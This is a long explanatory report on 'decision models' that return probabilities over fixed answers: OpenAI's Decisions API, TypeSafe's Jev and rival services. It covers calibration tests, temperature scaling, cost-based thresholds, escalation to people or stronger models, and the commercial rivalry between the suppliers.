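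Levin says 20 tickets are too few to choose a real threshold and recommends labelling at least 100 to 150 examples of each answer. If only one ticket in ten asks for a refund, for example, the help desk would have to read about 1,000 randomly chosen tickets to find 100 refund requests.

The company may already have labels, such as the team that resolved each ticket. Levin advises checking that those records are correct and that they answer the same question as the model. For example, if the billing team resolved a technical fault because someone there happened to know how to fix it, the record would be a bad label for "Which team should handle this ticket?"

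### Jev on 1,232 banking messages

Islam's test is much larger and measures calibration directly, but it tested Jev, not OpenAI's model. On 30 September she gave Jev 1,232 customer messages from Banking77, a public dataset of questions to a bank sorted into 77 intents, such as a lost card or a failed transfer. The API calls cost about nine cents.

Jev was right 79.5% of the time, but its average confidence was 88.1%. The ECE was 0.086, equal to the gap between those two figures. As in the invented example above, that means Jev was overconfident across more or less the whole scale.

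However, Jev was overconfident mainly in the answers it rated below 1.0. It gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.0, and 97.5% of those were right. The other answers had an average confidence of about 80%, but only about 67% were right. Of the answers rated 0.6 to 0.7, 44% were right, about 20 points below the stated confidence.

A bank could still make good use of these scores. Islam calculates that a bank that wanted 95% of its automatic answers to be right could handle about 58% to 60% of messages without a person. But it would have to set the threshold by measuring precision on its own labelled messages, because the stated figures wouldn't give it the right one.

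The very bottom of the scale was less reliable. In 6.2% of messages, or about 76, Jev gave the correct intent a probability of exactly 0. Neither setting a threshold nor trying the model's second choice can recover the correct intent in those cases. The dataset has some wrong labels, which may explain a few of them. OpenAI's API can also return 0.0, as it did for Willison's pelican photo, but a developer shouldn't read that as "impossible".

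Sorting messages into 77 intents, many of them similar, is much harder than choosing among four teams, so the help desk would probably get fewer answers with middling confidence. It can't assume that those answers would be better calibrated.

### Correcting the figures with temperature scaling

A developer who has some labelled examples can correct overconfident probabilities without retraining the model. The simplest method, temperature scaling, uses those examples to choose the temperature, T, that divides the scores before softmax:

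qᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + … + e^(zₖ/T))

Here zᵢ is the original score for option i, and qᵢ is its corrected probability. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it.

A customer of a decision API usually sees only the probabilities. That is enough, because raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 is mathematically the same thing:

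qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + … + pₖ^(1/T))

Suppose a ticket is scored 0.65 for billing, 0.25 for account access and 0.10 for sales. With T = 1.5, these become 0.55, 0.29 and 0.16. Billing is still the top option, so the correction doesn't affect accuracy. The calculation needs the probability of every option, not only the top one.

To find T, the developer tries different values on the labelled examples and keeps the one with the lowest average penalty. The penalty is the same negative logarithm used to train models. Because T is a single number, a small set of labels can be enough. Guo and colleagues found the method "surprisingly effective" on most of their datasets, even compared with more elaborate methods.

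Islam tried it on Jev's banking answers. She fitted T on 50 labelled messages and measured the ECE on messages she had held back, repeating this over 50 random splits. The median ECE fell by about a third, from 0.092 to 0.059. Using 400 labels instead of 50 lowered it only to 0.058. More labels wouldn't remove the rest of the error, because T is a single number and can't correct each part of the scale separately.

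Temperature scaling also can't change a probability of exactly zero, because the second formula raises each probability to a positive power and zero stays zero. The 6.2% of messages where Jev gave the correct intent a probability of zero therefore stay wrong, and an answer at exactly 1.0, with zero for everything else, stays at 1.0. A developer could first replace the zeros with a very small number, but would have to choose that number.

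Temperature scaling is also limited for a predicate because it can move probabilities towards or away from 0.5, but never across it. In Saha and Husain's example, the failures at 0.40 would stay below 0.5 whatever the value of T. Platt scaling avoids this by fitting two numbers, one that stretches the scores and one that shifts them all up or down. Isotonic regression is more flexible still. It replaces the scale with a series of steps, requiring only that a higher original score never gets a lower corrected probability. The more flexible methods generally need more labels because they have more to estimate.

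### Does calibration carry over to new kinds of data?

Language models trained on one kind of text tend to be less well calibrated on another, and the tests of Jev published in 2026 differ on whether its confidence is too high or too low. Islam compares her results with several of these tests.

Rafe and Das tested Jev on police descriptions of road crashes in Texas, using human labels as the reference, and found it slightly underconfident. Its calibration slope was 1.63. The ideal is 1, and a higher slope means the probabilities are not extreme enough. If the slope were the only correction needed, answers marked 80% would have been right about 91% of the time. The error was already small, at 0.023, and Platt scaling or isotonic regression reduced it to 0.007 on data not used for fitting.

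Jev was overconfident on banking messages and underconfident on crash reports. A company that fitted a temperature on the banking messages and applied it to the crash reports would have made the probabilities worse. Rafe and Das call transfer "a hypothesis rather than a finding", because they studied only one state, one version of the model and one set of questions.

The most extreme result comes from a test with a fair die, posted on GitHub. Over 400 trials, Jev picked face 1 every time, with an average probability of 82.9%, but was right only 19% of the time, close to the one in six expected by chance. Jev was similarly overconfident in Ding and colleagues' coin toss, where it gave heads a probability of 0.80. Neither test is much like sorting tickets, but both involve a question that the context can't answer. The same problem would arise if a help desk sent a new customer's first message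 and asked whether that customer will cancel within a year. The model might return a confident figure even though the message gives no basis for one.

Islam quotes Alex Molas's rule of thumb, which is to treat Jev's outputs as good scores for ranking examples rather than as good probabilities. It seems reasonable to treat OpenAI's outputs the same way until someone publishes a large calibration test of them. Saha and Husain's results support using them for ranking, at least for predicates. There is already reason for caution with choices, because the API has given two identical options probabilities 79 percentage points apart. Temperature scaling could narrow such a gap but not close it.

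A correction can also go out of date. If the help desk fits a temperature in November and the company launches a new product in January, the new tickets may be harder and the correction may no longer suit them. It could also stop fitting if OpenAI updates the model. Every few months, the company could have staff label about 100 recent tickets and rebuild the table of stated and actual accuracy, with only three or four groups so that each has enough tickets to give a useful estimate.

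## How do developers use the confidence score in place of language model calls?

Developers mostly use the confidence score to decide whether their software can act on its own or should pass the case to a person or a stronger model.

Developers used to give many of these jobs to chat models. *Typed Probabilistic Decisions in Java with Decision Models and Spring AI* (Vitale, 2026) gives spam checks and picking a data source as examples.

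### Routing a request to a team, tool or model

To route a request, the program sends a choice question to the model and directs the request according to the answer. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) uses a ticket similar to the help desk's. There, one request to a decision model replaces an ordinary language model call that writes the team, the urgency and the refund answer as JSON.

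The options can also be tools, such as "look up the invoice" or "search the help articles", or other models. A chat service might send a question about opening hours to a small model and a contract dispute to a large one.

Ganglani recommends a version of this that he calls "gate then generate", in which developers first use the Decisions API to determine whether the expensive model needs to run. He sees teams call a large model for reasoning, then a classifier for the decision, then the large model again for the writing. He thinks the API can replace the classifier and, in many cases, the first large-model call.

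He also recommends applying ordinary rules before calling the API. If a ticket arrives through a form called "Dispute a charge", the program can send it to billing without using any model.

Rules can also do better than a decision model. Zinner (2026), in *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)*, compared Jev with the scoring rules that a newsletter already used to rank incoming stories. When only 85 of the 169 stories could be reviewed, the rules found 50 of the 59 important ones and Jev found 39. The importance labels came from the newsletter's past decisions, which may have favoured its rules.

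Routing doesn't produce the reply to the customer, so a person or another system still has to write it. Tools often need written input too. The API can choose "search the help articles", but it can't write the search query. The program has to build the query from data it already has, or make an ordinary language model call.

### Checking a condition before an action

A predicate can also check a planned action before it happens. Datadog scores the risk of an agent's commands this way, and Copes (2026), in *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model*, plans to put a similar check in front of shell commands. The help desk could check every automatic reply with the question "Does this reply contain another customer's details?" The check replaces a second language model call or a person's approval. Some products had no such check before, because the methods available were too slow.

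OpenAI offers a similar built-in option. Since 30 October, developers using its Agents API have been able to let a model approve or deny an agent's requests to use tools, based on the conversation's intent and the risk. OpenAI bills for the additional tokens this uses.

When a check fails, the agent usually needs a written reason, because it can't tell from a risk of 0.8 which part of the command is dangerous or how to fix it. The program can get that reason from an ordinary language model call, made only for blocked commands, which should be a small share of the total.

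### Grading what another model wrote

Many companies use one language model, known as an LLM judge, to grade the output of another. Saha and Husain describe decision models as a low-cost alternative. They prefer pass-or-fail grades to grades on a scale because pass-or-fail grading forces the company to write clear criteria.

A company that wants an overall grade can build one from several narrow questions. To grade a start-up pitch, for example, TypeSafe AI's documentation advises asking separately about market size, technical feasibility and differentiation, then combining the answers with a formula in code. If priorities change, the developer changes a weight instead of rewriting a prompt.

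Suppose the help desk grades draft replies on whether the facts are right (weight 50%), whether the reply answers the question (40%) and whether it is polite (10%). A draft that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 gets a weighted total of 0.865. A draft that scores 0.1 on facts because of a wrong refund amount, and 1 on the other two, still gets 0.55. That could beat a vague but harmless reply, so the program should reject any draft below a minimum score on facts, whatever its total.

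Grades show how often replies fail, but not why. To improve the replies, a team also needs a person or an ordinary language model to read the failures and write down what went wrong.

### Acting on confident answers and escalating the rest

The remaining pattern, which can be combined with any of the others, uses the confidence score to decide which cases to automate and which to send to a person. Copes's sample code for sorting messages from would-be sponsors sends a price list if the probability of a real sponsorship request is above 0.9 and the product is a developer tool. It queues everything else for a manual reply. Snowflake's *Cortex AI Functions*, the documentation for a decision model inside a database service, describes the same split between automated action, human review and a fallback. Box sends its lower-confidence documents to reviewers.

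An agent built on an ordinary language model can also escalate if its prompt tells it to ask when unsure, but the developer can't see what threshold it uses. With a decision model, the developer sets the threshold as a number in their own code. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) studied language models' implicit thresholds for acting, using recorded human decisions in five fields, including loan approval and content moderation. The models' thresholds varied a lot, and neither model size nor architecture predicted them.

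Written answers are most useful for escalated cases. A stronger model may need to write out its reasoning to get a hard case right, and a reviewer may want a short summary of a long ticket.

### Working out the threshold from costs

Suppose the help desk asks about each message, "Does the customer report that someone else has got into their account?" If the program acts, it locks the account until the customer confirms their identity. Suppose also that a needless lock costs the company $1 in staff time (C_wrong) and that failing to lock an account after a real break-in costs $9 (C_missed), both invented figures.

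If *p* is the probability of a break-in, the average cost of each course is:

- acting: (1 − p) × C_wrong, because the lock is needless only when there was no break-in
- not acting: p × C_missed

Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_wrong is less than p × C_missed, which rearranges to:

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

If locking an account unnecessarily costs $1 and missing a break-in costs $9, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. At a break-in probability of 0.2, locking the account costs $0.80 on average and leaving it open costs $1.80, so the program should lock it even though there was probably no break-in.

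If the severity of the two mistakes were reversed, the threshold would be 0.9. A developer who keeps the usual default of 0.5 is assuming that both mistakes are equally bad. Saha and Husain compare criminal trials, which set a high bar to avoid convicting innocent people, with cancer screening, which may accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose the model gives 0.08 to a group of messages, but 20% of them report a break-in. The program leaves those accounts open, at an average cost of $1.80 each, when locking them would cost an average of 80 cents.

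A company that has labelled tickets can avoid relying on calibration by adding up what each threshold would have cost. For example, with invented results for 1,000 old tickets:

| Threshold | Needless locks | Missed break-ins | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70 | 3 | $97 |
| 0.2 | 35 | 5 | $80 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 14 | $132 |

Of the three thresholds, 0.2 costs the least here, although the formula gives 0.1. This method only requires that the model rank break-ins above other messages reasonably well. The company should confirm the result on tickets it didn't use to choose the threshold.

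When mistakes are very expensive, the confidence threshold is too high to verify easily. If running a bad command could delete a database at a cost of $10,000, and holding back a good one costs $1, the program should run a command only if its confidence score is above 0.9999. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 commands scoring above that threshold are wrong, a company would need about 30,000 labelled examples of them with no mistakes. Few companies have that many, so a person should approve commands that could do this much damage.

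Developers can also escalate a message to a person. Suppose a check by that person costs 50 cents and is always right. Leaving the account open is cheaper than a check when p × $9 is below 50 cents, or p is below about 0.06. Locking it is cheaper when (1 − p) × $1 is below 50 cents, or p is above 0.5. Messages in between should go to the person. A check that costs more than 90 cents is never worth buying, because even at the least certain point, p = 0.1, locking the account or leaving it open costs only 90 cents.

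Ganglani acts on predicates that score 0.9 or above and escalates those between 0.4 and 0.6. By the same arithmetic, that escalation range would suit a company if both kinds of mistake cost it the same and a second opinion costs 40% as much as a mistake. He gets the second opinion from a more expensive model, and the call usually costs less than a cent, so most companies should probably escalate over a wider range.

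### What escalation saves on 10,000 messages

All the accuracy figures in this example are invented. The help desk receives 10,000 messages and sends them all to the Decisions API. 8,000 clear the threshold, and the API gets 98% of those right, leaving 160 errors. The other 2,000 go to a stronger model, which gets 95% right, leaving another 100. The total is 260 errors, or 2.6% of all messages.

Suppose the stronger model is GPT-6.1 Sol, which costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's changelog. If each message has 400 input tokens and Sol generates 300 tokens of reasoning and answer, Sol costs 0.38 cents per message, compared with 0.004 cents for the Decisions API.

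Comparing the alternatives also requires assuming that the API would get 80% of the 2,000 doubtful messages right if they weren't escalated, and that Sol would get 99% of the 8,000 easier messages right. Sol's 95% accuracy applies only to the doubtful messages, which are harder.

| Method | Errors | Model cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions API only | 560 (5.6%) | $0.40 |
| Decisions API, doubtful messages to Sol | 260 (2.6%) | $8.00 |
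| Everything to Sol | 180 (1.8%) | $38.00 |

Escalating the doubtful messages prevents 300 errors for $7.60, or about 2.5 cents each. Sending Sol the other 8,000 prevents 80 more, at about 38 cents each. If a misrouted ticket wastes a few minutes of someone's time, 38 cents is worth paying, so this company should send everything to Sol unless it needs the speed. This result depends heavily on how much better Sol is at the easy messages. If Sol also got only 98% of them right, sending them would cost $30 and prevent no more errors.

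Escalating to people takes far longer. At one minute each, 2,000 messages take 33 hours to read. A company with a small support team may have to set its threshold by how many messages the staff can read in a day.

### Decisions during a phone call

Callers notice delays that they wouldn't notice when waiting for an email reply. GPT-Live, OpenAI's voice model, sends lookups and other tasks to a backend and can keep talking while the backend works. The backend can be an OpenAI model or the developer's own system. The Decisions API makes quick decisions during the conversation, either when GPT-Live requests one or as each new piece of the transcript arrives.

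For example, the probability of "billing" might be 0.6 when a caller begins, "Hi, I'm looking at my October statement," and 0.95 once the caller mentions two payments. The application can then open the invoices.

The delay before the next action for Speak's language learners fell from 1.4 seconds to 0.13 seconds. People usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns in conversation, so learners would have noticed the old delay but probably not the new one. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* does not report the number of trials behind this result, which measures the speed of the action and not whether it was the right one.

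The application can also run decisions on what GPT-Live says. If GPT-Live starts promising a refund that the policy doesn't allow, a predicate could catch it, and the application could send an instruction to correct the response. OpenAI's guide to GPT-Live's backend warns that such an instruction doesn't cancel work already under way, so the application has to stop the refund separately.

A piece of transcript may stop mid-sentence, and OpenAI's guide warns that transcripts may contain mistakes. "I want to cancel" could continue with "my subscription" or "the second payment". An application can reasonably open an invoice after hearing half a sentence, because the invoice can easily be closed again, but it should wait until the caller has finished and confirmed before cancelling a subscription. OpenAI leaves permissions and confirmations to the developer's application.

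Repeated decisions are cheap compared with the call. A caller might say 750 words, or about 1,000 tokens, in five minutes. Requesting a decision every two seconds on everything said so far, with a 100-token question each time, takes 150 requests and about 90,000 input tokens, which cost 0.9 cents. GPT-Live costs 25 cents for the same five minutes, before other backend charges.

### Failures in use, and how to notice them

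An untested threshold of 0.5 can make a good model appear to fail. Zinner gave several decision models a rule and some facts, and asked whether the facts were enough to settle the answer. Cloudflare's Clef Flash was the best of the group at ranking the answerable cases above the others. But it scored all 120 of them below 0.5, the threshold Zinner had chosen in advance, so a program using that threshold would have rejected every one. The usual sign of this problem is that the program nearly always gives the same answer. If about 30% of customers ask for a refund but the program flags only 2%, the developer should check the threshold before replacing the model.

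When no option fits a message, the mistake usually shows up later, as tickets that one team keeps passing to another. An "other" option helps, but it can cover both clear messages that belong to none of the teams and messages too vague to place. A person should read the clear ones, while the program can answer the vague ones by asking the customer for details.

Zinner tested four decision models, not including OpenAI's, with one option for missing information and another for when the information is there but the right answer isn't listed. All four recognised missing information in all 12 cases. When the right answer wasn't listed, Microsoft's model and Clef Flash chose the correct option in all 12 cases, Perplexity's in 9 and Cloudflare's larger Clef in only 4. All four had made no mistakes with a single "none of these" option, so a developer who splits that option in two should test the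 new version separately.

A threshold, like a calibration correction, can stop working when the inputs or the model change. For example, the company might redesign its contact form or begin accepting screenshots. On 25 September, before the Decisions API's beta, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. The API runs on Luna, so a similar fix today could shift its probabilities even if the customer's code hasn't changed.

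A drop in the share of answers above the threshold can serve as an early warning, and measuring it requires no labels. If the share falls from 80% to 65% in a week, something has probably changed. Levin stores the model's answers in the same database table as the tickets, so checking the share takes only a short query. A steady share doesn't prove that the answers are still as accurate, because a model can be just as confident about new kinds of tickets and wrong more often.

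Errors are harder to spot in chained decisions, because each step can look fine on its own. For example, a program might decide that a ticket belongs to billing (0.95), that the problem is a duplicate payment (0.93), and that the customer wants the money back (0.91), then issue a refund. Each answer clears a threshold of 0.9, but if each figure is the chance of being right given that the earlier answers were right, the chance that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.93 × 0.91, or about 80%. The program should compare that product with the threshold before issuing the refund.

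Confident mistakes are the hardest to find, because the program sends only low-confidence cases to a reviewer. In the escalation example, 160 of the 260 errors were in the 8,000 messages that cleared the threshold. The company would hear about those errors only from annoyed customers or from staff who received the wrong ticket.

A company can address this by having staff check a random sample of the confident answers. In a sample of 200, an error rate of 2% would produce about four mistakes. If staff find twelve, the true rate is probably nearer 6%, and the company should raise the threshold or rewrite the question. Checking the sample takes a little over three hours at a minute per answer.

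## Was the API an answer to TypeSafe's Jev?

The Decisions API was probably, at least in part, an answer to Jev. OpenAI announced it two weeks after TypeSafe launched Jev, and the two products accept the same three types of question. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have said when it started the work. It may have already been working on the API, then changed or hurried it after Jev came out.

### From ChatGPT research to Jev

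Diogo Almeida, TypeSafe's founder and chief executive, used to work at OpenAI on teaching language models to follow instructions, the research behind ChatGPT. He co-authored OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an earlier model trained in a similar way. People ranked several answers to the same prompt, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained InstructGPT to write answers that the second model rated highly.

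This kind of training favours answers that people like to read. Almeida writes that he once thought chat models might lead to artificial general intelligence, but came to believe that something big was missing. He says his main question for four years has been why models so good at chat have automated so little.

Almeida argues that companies can't automate a task if they don't know when the model will fail. 杨 (2026), in *决策模型 Jev 爆火，开发商 TypeSafe AI 估值已达 75 亿美元*, relays a Bloomberg report in which Almeida describes a model that is as clever as Einstein 95% of the time and behaves like Mr Bean for the other 5%. He considers such a model useless for automation. For example, a help desk could cope with 5% of its tickets going to the wrong team if it knew which ones to check.

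TypeSafe worked for two years without announcing a product. Its launch post is dated 14 September 2026, a day before the date given in most coverage. Jev was in early access at first, and the company's website had a waitlist.

Almeida claimed that Jev was about as intelligent as existing language models on tasks that need only a quick judgement, and about a hundred times faster and more efficient. He gave response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds, compared with 3 to 329 seconds for frontier models. Jev cost $0.042 per million input tokens, and output was free. He admitted that TypeSafe "can't prove it isn't subsidized", but said he expected the price to fall.

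### A million users and a $7.5 billion valuation

Developers took up Jev quickly. In *Routing Agents with Jev and Laya*, Dubois (2026), who works with developers at IBM, describes adding it to a sample application nine days after the launch post. The application sent each customer request to one of four specialist agents. The original version used an ordinary language model call to choose the agent and had no real check on the quality of the choice or the agent's reply. Dubois thought decision models could do both the choosing and the checking.

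TypeSafe said Jev had passed a million users within days, according to 杨's article. By 9 October, it also claimed that about a third of the Fortune 500 had adopted Jev. TypeSafe didn't name the companies, and "adopted" could mean anything from one engineer's experiment to a system that handles every customer message.

Investors were interested too. The Information's *Jev Fervor Leads to Talk of Big Valuation Boost* reported talks about a funding round of $1 billion or more. On 9 October, TypeSafe AI announced in *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026) that it had raised $870 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Sequoia Capital and DCVC, an existing investor, took part. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, joined the board.

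A valuation of $7.5 billion is very high for a company with about 20 employees. TypeSafe says it processes several trillion tokens a day and that Jev makes a profit after operating costs, but it hasn't published its revenue. At the list price, a trillion input tokens bring in $42,000, so three trillion a day would bring in about $46 million a year. The valuation is more than 160 times that. The investors must expect enormous growth, new products or both.

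They also completed the round ten days after OpenAI announced a rival. They may have agreed the terms earlier, but the announcement evidently didn't deter them.

### How the two products compare

Jev has had newer versions since its launch, so the dates matter:

| | Jev | Decisions API |
|---|---|---|
| Question types | Yes/no, choice, score (September) | Predicate, choice, score (October) |
| Image input | No (6 October) | Yes (6 October) |
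| Price per million input tokens | $0.042 (14 September and 16 November) | $0.10, or $0.01 if cached (22 October) |
| Charge for output | None | None |
| Supplier's own response time | 70 to 500 ms (14 September) | About 150 ms (29 September) |
| Input size | At least 20,000 tokens | 1.05 million tokens |
| Availability | Early access (September) | General availability (22 October) |
| Where processing happens | US West Coast (14 September) | US or EU option (22 October) |
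| Zero data retention | No published terms found | For eligible customers (22 October) |

The 20,000-token figure for Jev is the length of the longest logs in Yang and colleagues' tests, not an official limit. A company with long contracts should ask TypeSafe for the actual limit.

Image support was the clearest difference between the two when the Decisions API entered beta. Willison wrote that day that OpenAI's model accepted images and Jev didn't. The help desk's double-charged customer sent a photo of a card statement, so a company using Jev then would have had to extract the text first. That takes extra time, and any misread amount would affect every answer that depended on it.

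Jev's **price** is lower for short tickets. It was still $0.042 per million tokens on 16 November, according to AI Founders' *Google Copied Jev's Decision API Down to the Word* (2026), a comparison on a Czech site for developers. A million tickets of 400 tokens each, including the question, would cost $16.80 with Jev and $40 with the Decisions API.

OpenAI's caching discount can reverse this. If the help desk adds its 2,000-token refund policy to every request, the bill for a million tickets is about $101 with Jev and $60 with the Decisions API, provided that OpenAI caches the policy. If *f* is the cached share of the input, the Decisions API is cheaper when:

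0.10 × (1 − f) + 0.01 × f < 0.042

That works out to *f* above about 64%. This assumes that both suppliers count tokens the same way and that TypeSafe has no caching discount of its own. TypeSafe's launch post lists only one input price.

The help desk should also put the repeated policy text in the `input` field, because OpenAI's changelog describes the discount as applying to shared input, and AI Founders quotes a developer who complained that the service "doesn't even cache questions". If the help desk put the policy in a question's instructions and OpenAI didn't cache it there, the same million tickets would cost $240.

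**Speed** is harder to compare because the two companies used different baselines. *Jev creator TypeSafe closes $870M round at $7.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports TypeSafe's claim that Jev is up to 200 times faster than some large frontier models, which can take minutes to answer. OpenAI claims a tenfold improvement over its own small model, Luna, so the figures don't imply that Jev is twenty times faster than the Decisions API.

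The absolute times are much closer. Artificial Analysis measured 92 milliseconds for Jev, and OpenAI reports about 150 for the Decisions API. According to Deutscher, TypeSafe claimed under 700 milliseconds in October, a looser limit than the 500 in the launch post. These times come from different tests, and distance from the server could affect them by more than the gap between them.

**Availability and data terms** favour OpenAI, especially for a European company. In October, TypeSafe's website still described Jev as being in early access, although a link to an API console had replaced the waitlist. The company promised "all the enterprise features you've been asking us for" without listing them. Before sending customers' messages to TypeSafe, a German help desk should get written terms on where the company processes them and how long it keeps them. With OpenAI, the help desk can choose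 EU processing, but it still has to find out whether it qualifies for zero data retention.

### Evidence that OpenAI was responding

The timing suggests that the API was an answer to Jev, but two weeks is very little time to develop a commercial service. Shipper had also tried the API before the developer day, so OpenAI had a working version less than two weeks after Jev's launch. OpenAI either built it extremely fast or started before Jev launched.

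OpenAI could move that fast because it was reusing Luna and already had the servers, billing system and customer accounts. Outsiders with far fewer resources also produced imitations within days. By 23 September, Dubois was writing about Laya, an open-source decision model with almost exactly the same request format as Jev. A format that close must have come after Jev's, or at least after Laya's makers had seen Jev's documentation.

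The design is better evidence than the timing. OpenAI released the same three types as Jev, with the same free output, when it could have let developers select several options at once, rank a list or ask for a number. Willison modelled his OpenAI plugin on one he already had for Jev, and called the design "*very* similar to Jev, at least conceptually".

The two services differ in some details. AI Founders reports that TypeSafe coined the word "noul" for a yes/no question, while OpenAI calls it a predicate. Jev takes a `state`, the program's current data, while Ganglani's example for the Decisions API uses a user message. The JSON support that OpenAI added on 22 October made its data handling more like Jev's.

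Several commentators treated the API as a response to Jev. Shipper called it OpenAI's answer to Jev, and the morning after the developer day, 杨 described Jev as the API's main competitor. Like anyone outside OpenAI, they could judge only from the products and the dates. Willison's term "Jev-style" describes the API's design, and he didn't claim to know why OpenAI built it.

### Evidence that OpenAI could have got there alone

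Returning probabilities over a fixed set of answers is much older than Jev, and OpenAI had sold similar tools before. In 2021 it released a test service called Classifications, in which a developer supplied a text, a list of labels and some labelled examples, and GPT-3 picked a label. OpenAI later withdrew it. OpenAI's Evals platform for testing models had one grader that chose a label from a list and another that gave a numerical score. These graders resembled the choice and score in the Decisions API, though they ran on ordinary language model calls.

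OpenAI also offers moderation scores, which rate text for harms such as violence and self-harm. In June 2026, three months before Jev came out, it began letting developers request these scores in the same call as an ordinary response. OpenAI sets the list of harms, so a help desk can't use the scores to detect refund requests. But letting developers write their own questions is not a large step from there.

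Ferreira (2026), in *Jev-like decision models are flooding the AI market*, reports a researcher's claim that TypeSafe copied Jev's architecture from the researcher's own earlier work. TypeSafe has published too little about Jev for outsiders to check this claim easily. If it is true, OpenAI could have learned from the same research rather than from Jev.

OpenAI could therefore already tell that such a service was possible, so Jev's main contribution was probably to show that developers wanted one. The Classifications service had been available years earlier but attracted nothing like a million users in its first few days. OpenAI already had most of the parts, so seeing that demand would have given it a good reason to assemble them quickly.

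The best guess is that OpenAI had relevant work under way and Jev influenced the final design and announcement date. A statement from someone on the team about when the project began could easily change this. TypeSafe doesn't seem to have accused OpenAI of copying. Its October funding notice doesn't mention OpenAI, though it includes the line "We've changed the path of AI".

### A feature of Luna or a new class of model?

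OpenAI presents the Decisions API as a faster way to use a model that developers already have. In its October announcement, OpenAI writes that the service "focuses Luna's intelligence on questions with bounded answers". The company compares the service's speed with Luna's rather than Jev's. In its documentation menu, OpenAI lists the developer guide directly below the Responses API, as another basic way to call a model.

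TypeSafe presents Jev as the first of "a new class of frontier models", with its own architecture and training method. Almeida contrasts it with existing language models on everything from inputs to cost, and calls it a "frontier-intelligence function call". A function is a piece of code that takes data and returns a result, so the phrase suggests that programmers should think of Jev as part of their software rather than something to talk to.

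OpenAI's approach is convenient for buyers. A company that already uses OpenAI can keep the same account and spending limits. It can send doubtful tickets to a larger OpenAI model, and it can connect decisions to GPT-Live without building the link itself. It can also easily check OpenAI's main claim by comparing the service with ordinary Luna on its own tickets.

The drawback is that the Decisions API is a small part of a large business. OpenAI develops Luna for all its customers, most of whom want written answers, and a change that helps them could shift a help desk's probabilities. OpenAI also drops products. It launched Agent Builder, a tool for designing agents, at its October 2025 developer day and announced the following June that it would withdraw the tool. It shut down the Assistants API, which many companies had built on, in August 2026.

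TypeSafe has a much stronger reason than OpenAI does to keep improving decision models, because they are its whole business. Customers who care most about calibration or speed might reasonably prefer a supplier that works on nothing else. Jev also placed well above OpenAI's service in both October rankings.

But a new class of model needs more evidence than a new way to use an existing one. TypeSafe hasn't disclosed enough for a buyer to judge whether its architecture and training explain Jev's results, and Jev was less well calibrated than advertised in Islam's test on banking messages. The buyer also depends on a young company with one main product. The $870 million makes TypeSafe less likely to run out of money soon, but it doesn't guarantee that the price will stay at $0.042.

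Jev doesn't produce text, so a company that wants written replies will need another supplier. The help desk could use Jev to choose the team and an OpenAI model to draft the reply, but it would then have two contracts, two sets of data terms and two services that could fail.

Choosing one supplier now doesn't rule out switching to the other later. The question types match, so most of the work in switching is rewriting the code that sends requests and reads answers. AI Founders warns that confidence thresholds may no longer be right after a switch, because different suppliers' models give different numbers for the same degree of certainty. The help desk should keep its labelled tickets, run them through the new service and set each threshold again before letting the program act on the answers.

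## Which other decision models can a developer choose?

By early December 2026, developers could choose from more than a dozen decision models besides OpenAI's and Jev. Microsoft sells one for less than half OpenAI's list price, Google sells one that accepts sound and video, and developers can download several smaller models.

### Microsoft-Decision-1

Microsoft released its model on 9 October, three days after OpenAI opened its public beta. The model was generally available from the start, 13 days before OpenAI's API was. Microsoft further trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, to score options in a single pass, according to *Microsoft’s new model helps AI agents judge their next move* (Pogorelec, 2026).

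The first version of Microsoft's decision model accepted only text, up to 32,768 tokens, and Microsoft did not release the weights, the learned numbers needed to run it elsewhere. These details come from PyTorchKR's *Microsoft, Jev 호환 API의 결정 모델 Microsoft-Decision-1 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of Microsoft's documentation.

Version 1.1 followed on 18 November, six weeks after the first release. It accepts images and is more than twice as fast, according to Microsoft (2026). It is also built on a different base model, Google's Gemma 4, although Microsoft had earlier said it planned to move to its own models and OpenAI's. A new base model will probably give different probabilities for the same ticket, so customers who upgrade should test their thresholds again.

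In Microsoft's tests, the first version averaged 83.5% accuracy over 36 benchmarks, slightly ahead of Jev's 82.3%, but Microsoft chose the benchmarks. On 10 October, Benchmark Heaven's independent JevBench ranked the model seventh of 14 similar services, below Jev and OpenAI's API, as PyTorchKR points out. Version 1.1 averaged 78.8% in Microsoft's tests, but over 102 benchmarks, so the two versions' averages aren't comparable.

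Microsoft also uses the model internally. Xbox researchers used it to sort more than 10,000 pieces of player feedback into fixed categories, and Microsoft reported quality competitive with GPT-6 Sol at one two-hundredth of the cost. The cost figure is plausible because Sol's list price for input is 48 times higher, and its output costs extra.

### Google's Gemini Decision 1

Google launched Gemini Decision 1 and its Gemini Decisions API on 11 November. *Google enters decision model market with Gemini Decisions API* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that developers can send up to 256,000 tokens of text, images, audio and video. The help desk could therefore send a screen recording of a fault, or a voicemail without transcribing it first.

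Gemini's input price is $0.10 per million tokens, the same as OpenAI's, and output is free. *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026) advertises up to 1,000 questions in one pass, compared with OpenAI's 400 per request. It gives a median time of 150 to 250 milliseconds from request to answer, including 50 to 100 for the model's own computation. Those figures apply to contexts of up to 16,000 tokens, so a developer with longer documents should measure the delay separately.

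Google says its Gemini model beat Jev and OpenAI's API on seven of nine benchmarks, but Google ran the comparison itself, as Microsoft did for its own model. In Dialpad's independent test, Gemini was much better than OpenAI's API at recognising customer requests that matched none of the listed options.

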